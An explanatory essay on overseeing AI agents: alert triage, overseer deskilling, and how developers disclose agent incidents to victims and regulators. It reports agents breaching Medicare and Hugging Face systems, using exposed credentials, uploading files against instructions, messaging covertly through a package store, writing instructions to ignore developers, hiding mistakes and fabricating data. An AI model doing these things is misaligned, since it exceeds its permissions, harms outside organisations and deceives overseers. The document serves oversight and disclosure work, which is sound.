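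Staff may also reasonably object. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Overseers who expect this may refuse every doubtful action to protect their scores. A company would get more reliable results if it used the tests to adjust workloads and kept them out of pay reviews.

### Letting software look first

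Another model can triage the alerts by checking each one and dismissing those it considers false. Suppose it receives the 1,009 daily alerts from the first row of the base-rate table, dismisses 98% of the false ones, and keeps 90% of the real ones. The overseer then gets about 29 alerts a day, and precision rises from 0.9% to 30%.

With triage, the company misses nearly one more violation per day. It now misses about three every two days, up from one before triage. The overseer may still catch more violations, because nobody could have read 1,009 alerts properly. But nobody sees the violations that triage dismisses, and if the triage model resembles the monitored agent, it may accept the same bad excuses.

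Checking a random sample of the dismissed alerts is a slow way to find violations that the triage model missed. In this example, a person who checked ten dismissed alerts a day would find a real violation only about once every 100 days. Planting known violations among the alerts that the model receives would reveal its miss rate much sooner. Random checks are still worthwhile because they can reveal kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant.

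Snowflake took a more expensive approach in its trials. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every record, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. This catches some violations the detector missed, but not those that all three models miss. Running three models on every session may also cost too much outside a trial.

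Software can also handle a problem without telling anyone. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks a harmless action, the agent usually tries another way, so a false alarm delays the agent by a few seconds and doesn't interrupt a person. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, most blocks would be false alarms if only 1 in 10,000 actions were dangerous. That would be awful if every block triggered a phone call, but it is tolerable when the agent can handle the block itself.

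Agents that check company policies before acting could prevent some alerts. In *Think Before You Act*, agents in a simulated supermarket supply chain compare each planned action with the company's policies, then go ahead, correct themselves or ask a person. Across four scenarios with ten runs each, the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and all 19 escalations were justified. The check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

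The paper presents the lack of false escalations as a way to avoid alert fatigue. But half of the runs were supposed to end in an escalation, so only the other 20 could have produced a false one. Zero false escalations in 20 runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, and the base-rate example needs a rate closer to 0.01%. The agents also missed one of the 20 escalations they should have made. In that run, the agent had to decide whether to submit a $45,000 order under a rule that required human approval above $10,000. According to the paper, it found the right rules but reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion.

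An agent's reasoning can spare an overseer a false alarm, but the same reasoning can also hide a real violation. A fixed rule in the policy engine would have caught that order every time, so the engine should still check each call after the agent has.

### Oversight that weakens over time

A break can restore an overseer's attention, but some harm to their skills may take months to appear and longer to repair. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

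For example, an accountant who used to reconcile invoices by hand would know that there is no reason for a supplier's invoice to recommend a file-conversion service. After two years of approving an agent's work, the same accountant may have forgotten what a normal invoice looks like, and a new colleague may never have learned. A 30-minute rest won't help either of them, because the problem isn't tiredness.

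Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, although this uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the company. They also recommend that overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This makes it harder to agree by default but slows every decision, so it is probably best reserved for serious cases.

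Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites comes from people using AI to write or code, and some of it is users' own reports. This evidence supports the concern about lost skills, but it doesn't show how quickly a professional overseer gets worse at judging alerts. They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The reply is reasonable, but people may still adapt to some extent. A company can find out by comparing its overseers' results on similar planted tests a year apart.

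Alert fatigue could also affect the agents through a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired overseers approve confident summaries without checking them, a developer who counts those approvals as successes may train the next model to write more confident summaries, which overseers would find even easier to approve without checking. A developer can weaken this loop by auditing a sample of approvals before training on them and excluding those from overseers who had just missed a planted test.

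## Telling people outside the organisation

Even if the overseer handles the invoice agent's alert perfectly, revokes the credential and finds the planted instruction, the 200 suppliers whose bank details went to the conversion service are no safer. They could warn their banks, and warn their customers about fake invoices, but only if somebody tells them about the leak. The people who control the agent receive the internal alert, but they can't take these steps for the suppliers.

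Outsiders may also have evidence that the company lacks. Only the conversion service knows who opened the file the agent sent. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the agent's logs show the commands it ran, but the server's owner can find out whether anyone else has used the same weakness.

### One event, three messages

An affected organisation, the model provider and a public authority each need different information, so the company shouldn't forward the internal alert to all of them.

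| Recipient | What they need first | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Which of its systems or data the agent touched, when, whether the access is still open, and whom to call | Other victims' names, and details of the agent that don't help with the response |
| Model provider | The exact model and version, the task, the tools, and the steps before the violation | Personal data that played no part in what the agent did |
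| Authority | What happened, how many people it affects, whether it is contained, and which legal duty may apply | Findings that aren't ready yet, and individuals' names unless the law requires them |

Security is a good reason to keep an unrepaired weakness out of a public report, but the system's owner should still get the details, because the owner can't fix the weakness without them.

The affected organisation may also want to keep the event quiet. In 2026, OpenAI told dozens of organisations, including government bodies and universities, that its software had interacted with their websites in unintended ways, and let them decide whether to go public, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026). Letting a victim decide whether to be named is fair, but if a university stays silent, its students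 may not know that an agent got into their records. The developer can still publish what its model did without naming the university.

Privacy protection can make notification impossible. Infostart also reports that OpenAI's models uploaded users' images to online platforms. OpenAI said the images came from people who had agreed to let it use their data to develop models. It had removed the personal data and the links between images and accounts, and couldn't restore them. That protects the users if a stranger finds the images, but it also means OpenAI probably can't work out whom to tell.

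### Three breaches and three kinds of delay

An outsider can hear about a violation late because people were slow to notice it (late detection), to understand the signs they saw (late recognition), or to pass on what they understood (late notification). Better monitoring helps with late detection but not with late notification. Three cases from 2026 involved different combinations of these delays.

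| Case | Detection | Recognition | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | Part of the next 29 days, while OpenAI checked the facts | The rest of those 29 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | About 8 weeks from the first warning signs | About a day |
| Three unnamed organisations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, with three to four months in total before the public disclosure |

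Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages, which the government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The team emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10.

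The whole delay was 83 days in Australian time. The usual figure of 84, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, combines an American date with an Australian one. The review took at most 54 of the 83 days, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29.

OpenAI attributed the second part to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the evidence later. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*,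 2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19.

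The wording may have contributed to this. As Information Age describes it, the email was about a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified. That sounds like a researcher's helpful tip, and the agency triaged it like one, rating the impact as low. An invented alternative could have begun like this:

> An OpenAI agent entered your Medicare statistics portal without permission and read non-public files between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on June 19. The weakness it used may still be open. Please call our security engineer on this number at any hour. We have found no sign that the agent read patient records, but we are still checking and will write again tomorrow.

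This version starts with the intrusion and the open weakness, and separates what OpenAI has found from what it is still checking. OpenAI should also have phoned. Any company that runs agents on the open internet needs a way to find the right security contact, and an organisation that receives such reports needs to make sure someone reads them promptly.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI passed on the news quickly once it understood what had happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On July 5 the security team opened an incident because heavy agent traffic had brought down the package store that housed the board. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board or the significance of the agents' messages. The team repaired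 the store, and the evaluations resumed.

Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. Three days later, an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package store. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and had told Hugging Face and the public by the end of July 21. Until then, Hugging Face had to respond without the agents' records of their actions.

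The newer monitors that OpenAI later tested on a replay of the incident would have caught it sooner, but someone would still have had to understand the alert. A team had seen the relevant behaviour in May, but the information didn't reach the people who later needed it.

OpenAI was much faster to report a flaw that agents had exploited in the package store's software. It had told the maker, JFrog, by July 8, three days after opening the incident. Security teams have long practice in reporting flaws to software makers, but much less in telling a stranger that "our agent has been in your system".

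Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, adds only that Anthropic had discovered the access recently and that the organisations were unidentified. Neither article gives the date Anthropic first learned of the breaches. Without it, readers can't tell whether the monitoring was slow, as it was if Anthropic found the breaches in late July, or the disclosure was, as it was if Anthropic found them in May. A public incident report should always state when the company discovered the breach and when it privately notified each victim.

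### Voluntary deadlines

Outsiders would also want to know about some agent behaviour that isn't a security breach. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI explained, in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. An unconfirmed claim in Global Security Mag that a company's "misalignment" label had kept a case out of public view may refer to this episode.

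On September 16 OpenAI published a disclosure procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. An unreleased model used summaries to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 in which it had written instructions to ignore developers' messages. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol aimed to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model tried to use access keys that strangers had exposed online, then fabricated the earnings figures it couldn't find. Models also uploaded files to public hosting services to cite them or search with them. In another incident, agents exchanged messages through the package store. In the last, collaborating agents put a workbook on public sites despite instructions to use only local files.

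Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think their managers have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership.

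A case doesn't need to have caused harm or be part of a pattern for OpenAI to report it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This is a welcome change from the reasoning in the wiki case. Each report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The reports don't show how often such incidents happen, and OpenAI says the first six don't reflect the full range or severity of known cases.

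The new deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's earlier delays. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates. OpenAI discovered the altered summaries on August 9, so even that case took 38 days to reach the public. It discovered the misuse of access keys on May 25, 114 days before publication. OpenAI apparently also didn't discover one October 2025 file upload until May 25, and a publication deadline can't shorten that seven-month delay before discovery.

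A case could also wait for weeks without missing a deadline if the deadline runs only from when staff place the case on a track. OpenAI could avoid this problem by publishing the dates when someone first flagged each case and when investigators classified it.

The weakest point is that the cases with no deadline are the most likely to involve an outside victim. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track with no deadline. Tom's Hardware suggests that this track also explains why the six reports didn't include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for over a month. Complex cases can reasonably have more time before publication, but telling the victim needs a separate and much shorter deadline. On September 18 an Australian minister's staff read about the six- and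 twelve-day limits in the news and asked Services Australia whether the limits applied to its own breach.

The Australian government had its own reasons to control the timing of publication. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. A short wait while the agency repairs its portal is reasonable, but an open-ended veto would let an embarrassed victim hide the incident from the public.

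OpenAI's procedure is voluntary, and there is no industry-wide standard. The company hopes others will adopt similar rules and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk listed incident response and disclosure as a separate topic, after containment, testing and monitoring.

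### When the provider can't read the evidence

OpenAI could investigate all these cases because the agents were its own. When a customer runs the agent, the provider may have no records to investigate. OpenAI offers eligible business customers zero data retention, which means it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Its automated checks then examine each interaction separately, so they would miss someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. An OpenAI manager gave this example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

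OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, checks related interactions together. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on systems that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer has. When software finds a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity and decides whether to act against the account. Even then, OpenAI's staff can't see the content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps those images for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

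This benefits a hospital, which can use the model without letting the provider's employees read patients' records. A thief who breaks into OpenAI's storage gets only encrypted files.

But OpenAI lacks the context that distinguishes an attack from ordinary work. Snowflake's reviewers needed the original requests and permissions to recognise that most sessions its monitor flagged were harmless. Suppose a bank's security team has an agent test the bank's own defences, and OpenAI receives the signal "cyberattack, high severity". OpenAI can then either restrict a customer that has probably done nothing wrong or leave a possible attacker with access.

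If OpenAI restricts the bank, the bank can appeal. Its staff look up the full alert in their own systems, find the sessions that caused it, and choose what to show OpenAI. A written authorisation, the list of permitted targets, and a record of the agent's actions with clients' data removed might be enough. If the bank won't share anything, it has little evidence to support its appeal, so a customer may have to give up some privacy to appeal successfully. A dishonest customer could send only the harmless sessions. OpenAI's preview gives no deadline for deciding an appeal and doesn't specify whether the customer keeps its access in the meantime.

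The arrangement also makes it harder to warn victims. If the bank's agent breaks into another company's server, OpenAI may learn that a serious cyber event occurred but not whose server it was. Only the bank could make the connection that OpenAI made for Hugging Face, and it may prefer to keep quiet. Contracts for such services should therefore require the customer to investigate serious alerts and notify anyone its agent has harmed.

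In August 2026, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and said it could hurt the business, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

Retention gives Anthropic's investigators records to read when they get an alert or an appeal, but it also creates a store of sensitive data that customers have to trust Anthropic to protect. Thirty days is fairly short, too. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach and about seven months to find the October upload. Those were OpenAI's own tests, with its own logs. But if a customer's violation stayed hidden that long, a 30-day log would no longer contain it unless an earlier alert had preserved the record.

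### Legal duties

AI-specific laws require some incident reports, mostly from model developers. The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a set threshold. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which are among the largest AI models.

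| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force since August 2025) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |
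| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority in the country where it happened | A first report may be incomplete, with a complete one to follow |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
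| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description |

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

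All these deadlines depend on when the company learns of the incident or, in New York, decides that it has had one. If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach and had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 15, which is 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day limit would have required the report 14 days earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before August 12, and a company that was still "validating" the facts could argue that the New York limit hadn't started.

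None of the four duties in the table requires the developer to tell the victim, either. If the Medicare breach had qualified under all four, OpenAI would have reported it to offices in Europe and the United States, and Services Australia would have depended on someone passing the report on. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

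### Violations below every threshold

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list includes deaths or injuries after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

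Most violations that an overseer sees are far below this threshold. An agent that searches for spare credentials, makes up earnings figures or uploads a file to cite it normally triggers none of these duties. The wiki hijacking didn't qualify either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI has signed sets deadlines, but not for that kind of event.

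The Medicare breach probably falls short of the reporting thresholds too, since it injured nobody and there is no evidence that the agent read patient records. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting them. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But an internal research model drove most of the attack, and Article 55 is aimed at models on the EU market. Under California's law, lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a greater catastrophic risk.

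Company size and compute also affect whether the frontier laws apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, depends on specific compute thresholds, unlike its older Preparedness Framework. An agent built on a smaller model could do the same damage without falling under these laws.

The company with the invoice agent only rents its model, and reconciling invoices isn't normally a high-risk use, so none of the four AI duties applies to its leak, but older laws may. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The regulation would cover a self-employed plumber's bank details but generally not a large corporation's, so the company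 could have to tell some of the 200 suppliers about the leak and not others.

Fraudsters can use both kinds of record, so the company should set a lower threshold than the law does and tell all 200 within a day, even if it doesn't yet know why the agent chose that service. The same rule would suit any case where an agent has read, changed or sent something belonging to an outsider without permission. Blocked attempts that never reached the outsider can stay in the internal record, unless they reveal a weakness that the outsider needs to fix.
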